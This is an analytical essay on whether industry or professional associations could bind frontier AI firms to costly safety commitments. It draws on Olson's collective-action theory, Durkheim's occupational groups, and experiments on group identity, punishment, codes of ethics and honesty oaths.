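# Professional and industry associations as a means of holding AI firms to shared safety commitments

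## What are occupational and sectoral associations, and why might AI firms need one?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to ask AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and to slow down. The heads of three rivals, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, publicly backed him. By the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were planning a body to write some of those standards and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

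All three are frontier AI firms, meaning companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they compete for the same customers and staff. They propose a collective safety commitment, which is a promise about safety that several firms make together and that each must give something up to keep. Other trades have long made such promises, usually through associations, which come in two kinds.

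An occupational association, such as a medical society or a bar association, is made up of individuals who do the same kind of work. A sectoral association, such as a trade association, is made up of firms in the same industry. Both hold conferences and issue codes of conduct, and people often don't distinguish between them, but the differences start to matter when an association asks its members to give something up.

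| | Occupational association | Sectoral association |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Individuals in one line of work | Firms in one industry |
| What members share | Training, skills, often a title | Customers, regulators, a public reputation |
| What the body can withhold | Good standing, sometimes the right to practise; insurance, journals, colleagues' support | Membership, a seal of approval, statistics, technical services |
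| Whom it can reach | A member in any job, but not the member's employer | A member firm and, through it, the staff, but not a firm that stays outside |

Much of an association's power over its members comes from what it can withhold from them. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives American examples. Many states required every practising lawyer to belong to the state bar, so lawyers could not leave it and keep practising. No such law required doctors to join the American Medical Association, but a doctor who fell out with the local medical society could still suffer for it. One who had founded a cooperative hospital lost his membership, and with it his malpractice insurance and the colleagues who might have testified for him in court. University teachers' political association had less to withhold, because separate learned societies controlled the scholarly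 journals and conferences. Olson thought this was the most likely reason that professors never matched doctors' influence.

According to Olson, trade associations attract members by offering trade statistics, credit references on customers, technical advice and help collecting bills. These services may be valuable to a small manufacturer, but a company the size of Google would hardly miss them.

Both kinds of association also have limited reach. A medical society can discipline a doctor, but the hospital can hire another. A trade association can deal with the hospital directly, but only if the hospital has joined. The planned AI body already faces this problem. Its planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many of the developers who publish their models for anyone to download, according to a Chinese-language account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

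### Four jobs

An association may lobby, share information, write standards, or enforce them. A body can do any of the first three without the fourth.

The Chamber of Commerce of the United States lobbies for business in Washington, and nobody expects it to punish members for selling shoddy goods. Learned societies share information through journals and conferences, but a historian can ignore both without losing their job. Responsible Care, the safety and environmental code that the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989, is an example of standards without enforcement. Michael Lenox (2003) notes in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that for its first decade the programme let firms monitor themselves and had no record of expelling any that fell short.

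Enforcement differs from lobbying and providing information because it penalizes members instead of serving them. Lenox points out that trade associations depend on the support of firms that join voluntarily, and that many exist mainly to keep the cost of regulation down. If such an association enforced rules, its staff would have to discipline the firms that fund their salaries.

Some industries have nevertheless built bodies with that power. A self-regulatory organisation, or SRO, is a private body, usually funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under government supervision. The AI companies have in mind the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traced the idea to a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head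 of Google DeepMind, made in July. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) listed the new body's tasks as setting standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certifying outside auditors. Its planners had not set out any enforcement powers. As described, the body would do the third job, though the comparison with FINRA implies that it would also do the fourth.

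Firms can also make a collective commitment without an association. In late September, President Trump hosted technology executives for the signing of a voluntary safety pact, which is 308 words long according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* (2026). In early December, officials met six companies that had signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and aim to have a committee of its own board review its compliance a month later. Each company thus monitors itself, with an auditor it chooses, whereas an association would add monitoring by people who also answer to the other companies.

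### Why a firm that wants care may still cut corners

Suppose a company has a new model ready and believes that three more months of testing would make a serious accident less likely. The company bears the whole cost of waiting, since it loses three months of sales and may permanently lose some customers to rivals. Most of the benefit goes to the public, who are safer, and to other AI firms, who would all face suspicion and new laws after an accident at any one company.

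That last effect comes from shared reputation, which is the public trust that all firms in an industry rely on and any one of them can damage. In 1984, for example, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Lenox reports that the share prices of other chemical companies fell as well. Those companies had no part in the accident, and whatever they had spent on safety did not protect them.

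Each firm can therefore reason that it does better by hurrying, whatever the others do. If they are careful, its haste will do little harm to the industry's reputation, and if they are careless, its caution will not save that reputation. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without practising it. A chief executive may sincerely prefer that every company wait the three months and still decline to wait.

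Fear can also lead a firm to break a shared commitment. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of a two-sided AI race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, both sides would rather pause, but each is afraid that the other will exploit the pause. A frightened firm needs reassurance, because it would keep the agreement if it had good evidence that the others were keeping it. A free-rider would cheat even if it were certain of that, so it needs a penalty. It is hard for outsiders to tell which kind of firm they are dealing with.

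The weeks after the September declarations illustrate the competitive pressure. The International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* recorded that between 28 September and 8 October, Anthropic released two models, OpenAI began rolling out a new interface for ChatGPT, and Google announced a workplace agent. These launches are weak evidence of bad faith, since Amodei had written that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress. But none of these companies could assume that its competitors would slow down if it did.

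Amodei thinks competition can also push firms toward responsible practices. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but describes how Anthropic used hiring to counter it. When recruits chose the company for some responsible practice, he asked them to mention it to the firms they had turned down, and those firms almost always became more interested in the practice. If he is right, firms that adopt responsible practices benefit by drawing talent away from free-riders.

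Amodei has a stake in the matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the danger of a commercial race, but observes that Anthropic was winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The mechanism also has a built-in limit, as Lenox's account of pollution shows. Where outsiders can tell clean firms from dirty ones, they can reward the clean ones, which gives each firm its own reason to improve. Otherwise, they blame the whole industry or single out the most visible firm. Recruits and customers can see an AI company's published policy, but they can't easily see how thoroughly it tested a model before release or what it did with a worrying result. Amodei's first step, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, is an attempt to make such things visible.

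### Small groups and large ones

Associations form despite free-riding, and Olson's book explains why some groups organise while others with equally good reasons do not.

A collective good is a benefit that reaches every member of a group, including those who paid nothing towards it. If the good is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C* to provide, a member who receives a fraction *F* of the benefit gains by paying the entire cost alone whenever *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. For example, if a good is worth 100 and costs 20, each member of a group of four equal members receives 25, so any one of them would gain by buying it for everybody, though each would prefer that another did. In a group of fifty equal members, each receives 2, and nobody will pay. But if one of the fifty is large enough to receive 30 of the 100, it will pay, and the other forty-nine will benefit without paying.

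Small groups therefore organise more easily than big ones, and so do groups with one very large member. Big groups need compulsion or a separate benefit reserved for contributors, like the doctors' malpractice insurance. Mid-twentieth-century American trade associations fit this pattern. Of the 421 associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. In almost half of all trade associations, a handful of firms paid nearly half the cost.

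Even a small group will usually provide too little of a collective good. The largest member stops paying when another unit costs more than its own share of the extra benefit, even though the group as a whole would still gain from more. The smaller members add nothing because they already have what the largest one bought. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

On this reasoning, frontier AI should be easy to organise, since three companies are planning the new body and six met at the White House. But Olson also drew a distinction that makes this look harder. A firm that stays out of lobbying for a lower tax takes nothing from the others, but when firms hold back output to raise prices, one that stays out can sell more at the higher price and take the gains the others sacrificed for. This kind of restraint usually needs every firm in the market, so any single holdout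 can demand a lot in return for joining.

A safety agreement among AI firms has features of both. When one company benefits from a lower risk of disaster, the others benefit no less, but customers kept waiting by the careful firms can go to a firm outside the agreement. Olson allowed that a holdout does less damage if its costs climb steeply as it expands, and an AI company short of computer chips might be in that position. His comparison with price-fixing also helps to explain why Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". It can be hard for a competitor to tell whether firms have agreed to go slowly for safety or for profit.

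### Two rival answers

It is thus easier to get rivals to form an association than to get them to keep a promise once keeping it hurts them. Two main theories explain how an association might get its members to keep such promises.

According to the first, shared work creates loyalty and norms that bind. People with the same training and the same daily problems come to care what their peers think of them. They begin to identify as a group whose standing and rules are partly their own. Lenox summarises sociological research that applies this to industry: exposure and shame deter misconduct, new norms change what members want, and regular conversation between people at different firms makes each feel answerable to the rest. If so, an association with no power to fine anyone could still greatly influence how its members behave.

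The second theory is that a firm keeps an agreement only if it expects the other firms to notice a breach and penalize it. An association's penalties, or sanctions, can range from private criticism to fines and expulsion. Some who take this view would also want a public authority that can act if the association does not. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that letting the labs police themselves was "no substitute for hard law".

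Lenox leans towards penalties. His research with Andrew King on the chemical code made him doubt that informal pressure had done much there, though that was one industry in the early 1990s. He acknowledges that the law forbids competitors most of the harsher ways of punishing one another, and that a firm that joined voluntarily can escape a penalty by leaving. Olson's general argument also supports penalties, but he warned that it did not fully apply to small groups, such as frontier AI firms.

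Success stories alone cannot show whether members comply because of a common bond or because they fear punishment. In some New England lobster-fishing communities, fishermen would cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who took too many lobsters. Lenox rightly cites this as enforcement by punishment, but the people cutting the buoys were also neighbours who did the same work and probably had firm opinions about how a lobsterman should behave. Separating the two theories requires cases in which the common bond is strong and the penalties are weak, or the reverse. Members of a close-knit association should keep a burdensome promise even when nobody is checking if the bond explains their compliance, but should begin to break it soon after the checking stops if fear of punishment does.

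## Does doing the same work give people a shared identity?

In the preface he added to *The Division of Labor in Society* in 1902, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that people who do the same work can come to obey common rules willingly, provided they have a lasting organisation. He had made the case at greater length in lectures drafted between 1898 and 1900, published in English as *Professional Ethics and Civic Morals* (1957).

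### From shared work to shared rules

Durkheim observed that lawyers, judges, soldiers and priests of his time had professional codes, but business had almost none. Ideas about what manufacturers owed competitors, or what employers owed workers, amounted to a few vague phrases about loyalty, moderation and unfair competition. Only public opinion enforced these, and the public readily forgave people who succeeded. He called this condition anomie, a lack of rules that people feel they must obey.

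Durkheim thought anomie did damage in two ways. First, rivals fought until the stronger won, and the losers submitted only until they could fight again. Second, it harmed people's characters, because much of the population now worked in industry or trade, and someone who follows self-interest all day gets no practice in restraint.

Durkheim thought the remedy had to come from a group, because a habit becomes a rule only when a group puts its authority behind it. When employers and workers sign a contract without such an authority over them, he wrote, they only record how strong each side is. The weaker side has no reason to respect the contract once the balance shifts.

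The state could pass general laws, but economic life was too specialised and varied for officials to regulate in detail. Public opinion could not regulate it either, since most people do not know what a particular job involves and are only mildly shocked when someone neglects its duties. That left the people in the industry, who knew the work and could see when conditions changed. Hawkins (1994), in *Durkheim on Occupational Corporations*, points out that in *Suicide* (1897) Durkheim had settled on occupational groups after rejecting civic education, the state, religion and the family. Ruling out these alternatives did not prove that occupational groups would succeed, so he still needed to argue for them directly.

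Durkheim argued that people whose ideas, interests and occupation set them apart from others tend to seek each other out. Through constant dealings they come to see themselves as a group, grow attached to it and begin to consider it when they act. As they apply this attachment to everyday situations, they develop definite rules. Durkheim compared the process to family life. He argued that blood matters less to families than people suppose, because many societies let outsiders join a family easily and treated them as full kin. Families also hold together because their members live near each other, share interests or face the same danger, and colleagues may have all of these in common.

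Durkheim therefore predicted that the more closely a group coheres and the more often its members meet, the more rules it will have and the more they will respect them. Barristers fitted this prediction because they belonged to an order that met regularly and elected a council to enforce its traditions. Manufacturers in the same industry also knew one another through competition, but they met only by chance or at an occasional conference, and any common life a conference created ended when it did. By Durkheim's account, then, similar work is not enough. The manufacturers also needed an organisation to keep them in regular contact.

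His evidence came from history. Members of Roman craft associations worshipped a common god, dined together, paid for funerals out of a common fund and sometimes called each other brothers. Medieval guilds forbade butchers to sell dog meat and cutlers to cover knife handles with silk, which could hide plain wood. The cooks of Paris spent a third of the fines they collected on old cooks who had fallen into poverty. These examples make it plausible that a trade can produce loyalty and even honesty. But the guilds also punished people, as the cooks' fines show. As with the New England lobstermen, it is hard to separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of penalties.

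### A public body for a whole industry

Durkheim wanted each industry to have a national body with an elected council, "a kind of miniature parliament", to make rules on wages, working conditions and competition between firms. He did not want to revive the old guilds, which had served single towns and failed when large factories began to sell to whole countries. The country's parliament would set general principles, and regional boards would adapt the council's rules to local conditions. The national body would also run pension funds and settle labour disputes, and it might offer courses and concerts, because he expected people to become attached to a group that did more than regulate them. He saw little point in debating whether to make membership compulsory, since he thought nobody who stayed out could maintain their position for long.

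In Durkheim's proposal, the state would keep in close contact with occupational associations without absorbing them. Roman emperors had turned the craft associations into branches of the administration and forced people to stay in them, and the associations did not outlive the Empire. Durkheim also saw that national associations could make voluntary agreements across borders, but under the law of his day only a national body could have legal authority. That limit matters to any industry that sells worldwide.

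Unlike the body Durkheim proposed, a trade lobby is a private association of owners, and an industry may have several. Employees have no say in it, and it cannot give orders to firms. Durkheim described the employers' associations of his day in similar terms and considered them only a crude beginning. To match his design, the standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning would have to cover the whole industry and have researchers and engineers elect part of its council.

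### The case against Durkheim

Georges Palante, a contemporary of Durkheim, agreed with him that occupational bonds were powerful, and distrusted them for that reason. In *Esprit de Corps* (1899), he observed that priests, army officers and judges took on a whole way of thinking from their profession, while carpenters and foundry workers united only to defend their pay. He attributed the difference partly to the strict hierarchies in which priests, officers and judges worked. If he was right, sharing an occupation does not by itself determine how strongly people identify with it.

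Palante disliked how professions used loyalty. In his view, their members hide the profession's faults, turn on anyone who embarrasses it and prefer obedient colleagues to talented ones. They can also take away a dissenter's living. He thought people were freer the more groups they belonged to, but Durkheim was asking them to take their morals from one. His example of collective silence was Henrik Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People*, in which a spa town's inhabitants agree to keep quiet about contaminated water because the truth would ruin the baths. AI firms could face a similar temptation if one of them discovers a dangerous flaw, because their shared reputation gives them all a reason to keep it from the public.

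Durkheim reviewed Palante's essay and, as Hawkins reports, maintained that competition between occupational groups helps to protect personal liberty. He had argued in earlier work that occupational rules apply only to a person's work, and that the state can protect individuals from their group just as the group can protect them from the state. These are good answers to the fear that a profession would run its members' private lives. They are weaker against the silence in Ibsen's play, because outsiders cannot intervene if they do not know that anything is wrong.

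Talk of an industry's common work can also hide a conflict over who controls it and who profits. Hawkins contrasts Durkheim with the English socialist G. D. H. Cole, who saw guilds as a means for workers to take control of industry from its owners. Durkheim thought industry's problems were chiefly moral. Even if the public owned every factory, he argued, somebody would still have to decide on hours, pay and duties. But in a footnote to the 1902 preface, he wrote that employers and employees should organise separately and then send representatives to a joint council, because their interests were "too often rival and antagonistic". He also warned that no such arrangement could make contracts just while some people were born rich and others poor.

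Separate elections would at least bring the conflict into the open, but they might do little to resolve it. Durkheim wanted each side's share of the seats to reflect how important the public considered that side, which could simply reproduce the existing balance of power.

Durkheim himself raised the objection that an occupational group may look after its members at the public's expense, and so replace individual selfishness with collective selfishness. He admitted that by the eighteenth century guild masters were using their rules mainly to guard their own privileges, but he saw this as decay and a reason to reform the institution. He added that people who put a common interest before a private one are already acting morally, because they are making a sacrifice. This last argument is not good enough, since a firm in a price-fixing ring also sacrifices sales for the group while its customers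 pay higher prices.

Durkheim came to rely on more than the occupational group. Hawkins shows that in his lectures on moral education, first given in 1902, Durkheim insisted that people in every occupation must also share values with the rest of society. Kaufman-Osborn (1986), in *Emile Durkheim and the Science of Corporatism*, doubts that this would leave the public much say. He argues that Durkheim meant occupational groups to weaken ordinary people's ways of understanding society and to build support for the authority of social science. The same worry applies to AI, where researchers could agree among themselves on a level of risk that the public had never accepted.

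### Can firms have an identity in common?

Durkheim's argument concerns people, who, unlike firms, can enjoy being together and feel ashamed in front of colleagues. But a firm's managers have beliefs about what sort of firm it is, and managers at several firms may hold similar ones. Porac, Thomas and Baden-Fuller (1989) looked for such shared beliefs among Scottish makers of expensive knitwear in *Competitive Groups as Cognitive Communities*.

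Their theory begins with the fact that managers cannot follow everything that happens in a market. They form a simplified picture of it, including beliefs about who their competitors, suppliers and customers are and what a firm must do to succeed. They act on this picture, their actions change the market, and what they then notice changes the picture. Managers at rival firms solve similar problems and talk to one another, so their pictures become alike over time.

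The researchers studied 17 firms, most of them in Scotland, that generally knitted garments to shape on the machine rather than cutting them from larger pieces. Over six months they interviewed top managers at roughly six of the firms (about 35 per cent), and they also used industry data. They concluded that managers used shared beliefs to define their own companies and their rivals, and that these beliefs and the structure of the industry shaped each other.

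Porac and colleagues chose this industry because it was small, culturally homogeneous and rich in tradition, which made shared beliefs more likely there than in most others. Five of the 17 firms also belonged to one company, Dawson International, and another Dawson subsidiary supplied cashmere yarn across the sector, so some of the agreement may have come from common ownership. Han (2022), in *Competitive Categorization and Networks*, notes that research identifying groups of firms from managers' beliefs is hard to do on a large scale and hard to replicate, and that managers may overlook some competitors.

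Research on competing firms gives another reason to doubt that such beliefs amount to loyalty. Porac, Thomas and colleagues (1995), in *Rivalry and the Industry Model of Scottish Knitwear Producers*, argued that firms arrive at a common picture of their industry by watching one another and working out how to be different. Two knitwear makers could agree about who their rivals were and use that knowledge to take each other's customers. Peteraf and Shanley (1997) proposed that a group of competing firms can have an identity of its own, and cited limited evidence that belonging to a group which managers recognise can improve a firm's performance. But a firm can accept that benefit without being loyal to the group, while a safety commitment requires it to give something up.

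A common outlook also did not prevent the Scottish knitwear industry's decline. In a 2011 article revisiting their study, Porac, Thomas and Baden-Fuller noted that the industry had declined continually in the twenty years since they published it.

### What AI researchers have in common

AI researchers meet several of Durkheim's conditions. The leading firms recruit from the same pool, and Amodei and Anthropic's other founders came from OpenAI. Researchers from competing firms attend the same conferences every year and sometimes write papers together. In 2016, for example, Amodei, then at Google, and researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper on preventing AI accidents. AI researchers have far more contact with each other than Durkheim's manufacturers had, but they have no equivalent of the barristers' order, which has a council that barristers elect and must answer to.

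AI researchers do similar work but disagree about its dangers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who once worked in Hinton's laboratory, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio. Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned that AI might escape human control, while LeCun, then at Meta, dismissed the idea. Later that year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers broadly agreed that work on reducing AI's risks deserved more priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. If those views have lasted, a promise to spend more on safety research could draw on an opinion most researchers share, but a promise to slow down could not.

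Employees also have reasons to identify with their company. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Many owned a stake in OpenAI and expected a chance to sell some of it, so it is hard to tell loyalty from self-interest. Such stakes also blur Durkheim's distinction between employers and employees. Two researchers at rival firms may do the same work and agree about its dangers, yet both stand to lose money if their firms slow down.

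## Does a shared identity make people keep costly commitments?

Unlike the histories of guilds and lobster fishermen, experiments can separate loyalty from fear of punishment by giving people a group to belong to but no way to punish one another. Researchers have also tested whether professionals behave differently after thinking about their job, reading a code of ethics or signing an oath.

### Favouring a group and paying for it

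In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted participants into groups that meant as little as possible and kept the members anonymous. Each participant then awarded points to people in both groups, and most gave more to their own. Charness and Chen report in *Social Identity, Group Behavior, and Teams* (2020) that most later experiments had the same result. But participants in these experiments gave up nothing of their own to favour their group.

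A group label has much less effect when cooperating costs members money. In *Managing diversity by creating team identity*, Eckel and Grossman (2005) had teams play a repeated game in which each member could contribute to a common fund or keep the money. They concluded that "just being identified with a team is, alone, insufficient to overcome self-interest". Members cooperated more if they had first solved a problem together. In 2007 Charness and two other economists divided people by the colour of a slip of paper, which alone did not affect how they played. When members also received a share of one another's winnings, they cooperated with their own group at twice the rate in the other conditions.

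AI firms that promise to slow down are agreeing to take less, which is more like sharing a fishery than paying into a fund. In the 1980s the psychologists Kramer and Brewer ran three experiments in which people drew on a common resource. As it ran low, participants held back more if the researchers had stressed an identity shared by everyone using it. In a further experiment in 1986, with 88 undergraduates, some participants decided how much to take from a pool and others how much to give to one, although the possible outcomes were the same. Those deciding how much to give kept more for themselves. In large groups with a shrinking pool, stressing a collective identity had opposite effects in the two versions. Whether an identity helps may therefore depend on how members think of their promise, and an AI firm could see a delayed release either as restraint or as a donation to its rivals.

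Weng and Carlsson (2013), in *Cooperation in teams*, compared identity with punishment directly. They assigned 384 students in Beijing to teams of four for ten rounds of a game that rewards free-riding. In the simplest version, each student had 50 tokens and chose how many to contribute to teamwork. Each token contributed paid half a token to each of the four members, so the team got back two tokens but the contributor lost half a token. If all four contributed everything, each finished the round with 100. If one kept all 50 while the others contributed everything, that student finished with 125 and the others with 75.

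To strengthen shared identity, the researchers first had half the students play "human knot", a game in which everyone in a session stood in a circle, joined hands across it and spent ten minutes trying to untangle themselves. Half of the students could also punish a teammate by paying one token to take three from them. In every version, students learned what share of their own tokens each teammate had contributed.

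Without punishment, contributions rose for a few rounds and then fell, even though everyone could see who was free-riding. The knot game made no significant difference to teams whose members had equal amounts to spend, but it raised contributions in unequal teams, whose members had 80, 60, 40 and 20 tokens. Unequal teams contributed 13 percentage points less than equal teams without the game, but as much as equal teams with it. When members could punish, every kind of team contributed more, and the knot game no longer had a detectable effect.

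This result favours the view that penalties keep people to their promises, but the comparison was uneven. The students had shared an identity for only ten minutes, while the punishment was cheap, immediate and impossible to escape. Members of a real association may be able to hide a breach, or leave. Shared identity did help in unequal teams, and AI firms differ greatly in size and wealth.

People seem to form stronger bonds when they have known each other longer. Charness and Chen describe experiments in the Swiss army, which had assigned men to platoons at random. The men cooperated more with members of their own platoon, and favoured them more strongly than members of artificial groups favoured each other.

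Such loyalty can also weaken enforcement. Observers in the Swiss experiments punished a wrongdoer more severely when the victim came from their own platoon. In Papua New Guinea, members of two communities were more lenient towards wrongdoers from their own group. A laboratory experiment by Chen and a colleague found people 13 per cent less likely to punish bad behaviour by a fellow member. Another team, however, found that people punished unfair offers more when the offers came from their own group. The main victims of a careless AI company could be members of the public, who do not belong to any AI association. If loyalty were all that held the association together, its members might be slow to act on the public's behalf.

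### Bankers and coin tosses

A person who identifies with an occupation may also absorb its bad habits. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested this on 128 employees of a large international bank. They randomly assigned each employee to answer questions about work, such as how long they had been in banking, or about leisure. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, which nobody checked. Winning tosses could earn them up to $200 in total.

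This method cannot identify an individual liar, because about one honest person in 18 will get eight or more winning tosses out of ten by luck. But luck evens out across a group. If 61 people all tell the truth, their average will fall between 4.6 and 5.4 wins about 95 per cent of the time, so a much higher average means that some lied.

*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019), a later attempt to repeat the experiment, gives the original figures. The 67 bankers who had answered questions about leisure averaged 5.16 wins, which could easily be luck, while the 61 who had answered questions about work averaged 5.82, too many for luck to explain. Cohn and colleagues got similar results from 80 employees of other banks, but reminding 133 people in other industries of their jobs did not make them less honest.

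People in other industries averaged 5.78 wins, almost the same as the bankers who had been thinking about their jobs, so this result does not prove that bankers are unusually dishonest at work. The bankers who had been thinking about their leisure stood out for their honesty. Cohn and colleagues warned against calling bankers dishonest in general, or drawing conclusions about the whole industry from an unrepresentative sample.

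Rahwan and colleagues did not find the same effect elsewhere. Among 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region, those reminded of work averaged 5.40 wins and the rest 5.30. Among 148 in the Middle East, the averages were 5.69 and 5.49. Chance could explain either difference. The Asia-Pacific sample was large enough that an effect as big as the original would very probably have shown up, so thinking about work does not make bankers cheat in every region.

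This does not refute the original finding about one bank. The reminder may have failed in the Middle East, where bankers who had answered questions about work did not complete significantly more word puzzles with banking terms. Given two blanks followed by "ock", 47 out of 71 wrote "clock" and only two wrote "stock". Both research teams also thought that banks with poor cultures were less likely to let anyone test their staff. Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. An association that relied on firms to volunteer for inspection would have a similar problem, because the firms that most needed inspecting could refuse.

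### Whose norm, and which group?

People who identify with a group tend to do what they think it expects. In a prison experiment that Charness and Chen describe, inmates cheated about 60 per cent more on the coin task after being asked about their criminal past, while similar reminders had no such effect on people outside prison. In another study, men cooperated less when other men from their group were watching, and women cooperated more when watched by women. The researchers attributed this to men wanting to look formidable and women wanting to look cooperative.

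A stronger professional identity could therefore make AI researchers more careful or more reckless, depending on whom their colleagues most admire. It would support a safety commitment if they most admire the person who catches a dangerous flaw before release, but would make matters worse if they most admire the person who ships a model first. Durkheim expected regular contact to produce rules that restrain members, but experiments don't show that the rules will be good.

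People also belong to several groups at once. Chen and colleagues found that students cooperated more after being asked about the university they all attended, and coordinated less well after being asked about their ethnic backgrounds. An AI researcher might likewise act differently when thinking of the whole field than when thinking of an employer racing others in it. In one version of Charness's 2007 experiments, players faced a member of the other group while their own group watched, and they played more aggressively. This is discouraging for chief executives who negotiate a slowdown in front of their own staff and investors.

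Money can also outweigh the ties people form by working together. In another experiment, participants solved word puzzles together, received either a large or a small sum, and then chose partners for a contribution game. The richer participants tended to choose other rich ones over the people they had worked with. Even so, solving the puzzles together made people much more generous, raising contributions at best to well over 90 per cent of what they had. But Charness and Chen also cite evidence that people tend to follow a norm when it suits them and ignore it when it is financially inconvenient, as a costly safety commitment is by definition.

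### Reading a code and signing an oath

A profession can try to settle what its members should do by writing a code of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing. They recruited 63 students and 105 professional developers and told them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half were told that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The rest were told only that the company had strong ethical standards. All of them then said what they would do in 11 situations modeled on real dilemmas.

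The code of ethics made no significant difference to any of the 11 answers, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only during regulators' tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals considered ethical behaviour important to an organisation's success.

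The experiment was a weak test of professional identity, because only 51 of the professionals had heard of the ACM before, and people are unlikely to see a code as expressing the expectations of a group they don't know. Both halves had also been told that their company valued ethics, so the code may have added little. The study was fairly small and measured only what people said they would do. It does show that giving developers a code to read is not enough.

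None of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen case would have written the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious examples than from general principles. But students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

Taking an oath demands more of a person than reading a code does. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, studied 130 students from a leading French business school. Each saw the result of a die roll and reported it to a partner, whose choice of number then determined what both earned. Beforehand, the researchers invited 63 students, one at a time, to sign a solemn oath to tell the truth. All 63 signed, though they were free to refuse.

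Without the oath, 33 per cent of students told a lie that would cost their partner money, and the oath reduced such lies by 70 per cent. When a lie would benefit both players, 79 per cent lied, and the oath reduced these lies by only 14 per cent, which could have been chance. The students may have thought a lie that helped both players was harmless, but they also had far more to gain from it, about three euros compared with 30 cents. So the oath had a clear effect only where keeping it cost the students almost nothing. It made no difference whether the partner came from the same school, so a shared identity did not make the students more honest with each other.

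The effect of an oath also depends on the wording around it. In an earlier experiment with the same game, an oath reduced harmful lies from 36 to 17 per cent when the instructions called a false report a "lie", but only from 42 to 37 per cent when the instructions were neutral. By the same logic, a company that promises to be "responsible" can excuse itself more easily than one that promises to delay a release until a model passes a named test.

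Larger studies have found smaller effects. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), a study led by Janis Zickfeld, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who played an online game in which they could evade tax. Ten oaths increased honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven brought no significant improvement. Another set of experiments, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, also found a small average benefit, but in one of them the oath increased cheating. Making a commitment to another individual had no effect on dishonesty.

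The best evidence from a real workplace comes from the Netherlands, where everyone who works in finance has had to swear an oath since 2015, including a promise to make the customer's interests central. For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent 51 trained actors, posing as customers, to 201 bank branches. Each asked about a loan for an €8,000 car but had €12,000 in savings. Using the savings would have been cheaper for the customer, but a loan would have earned the bank money.

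With no reminder of the banker's oath, 46 per cent of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. When the customer first asked what the oath was for, 30 per cent did. When the customer instead asked how the bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath, the figure was 36 per cent, too close to 46 per cent to rule out chance.

All these advisers had sworn the oath, so the study cannot show how they would have behaved without one. It does show that a reminder of the oath when advisers make a decision can matter years after the ceremony. It is less clear whether the reminder appealed to their conscience or served as a warning, because Dutch bankers can face disciplinary action for breaking the oath and a customer who mentions it may seem likely to complain.

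### From employees to boards

Students and bank staff in these studies mostly decided alone, for stakes of $200 at most. A company's directors decide together about other people's money. They owe the company legal duties and have lawyers to advise them, and a delay they approve could cost billions of dollars. An experiment on employees may help predict whether an engineer will report a problem, but it provides little evidence about whether the board will postpone a launch because of that problem.

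Some experiments have compared groups with individuals. Charness and Chen describe a game in which one player sends money to another, who can choose to return some of it. Groups of three sent about 20 percentage points less than individuals. In a similar game, people deciding on behalf of a group of three also sent less than people deciding for themselves. If boards behave the same way, directors may be less willing than their employees to rely on a competitor's goodwill.

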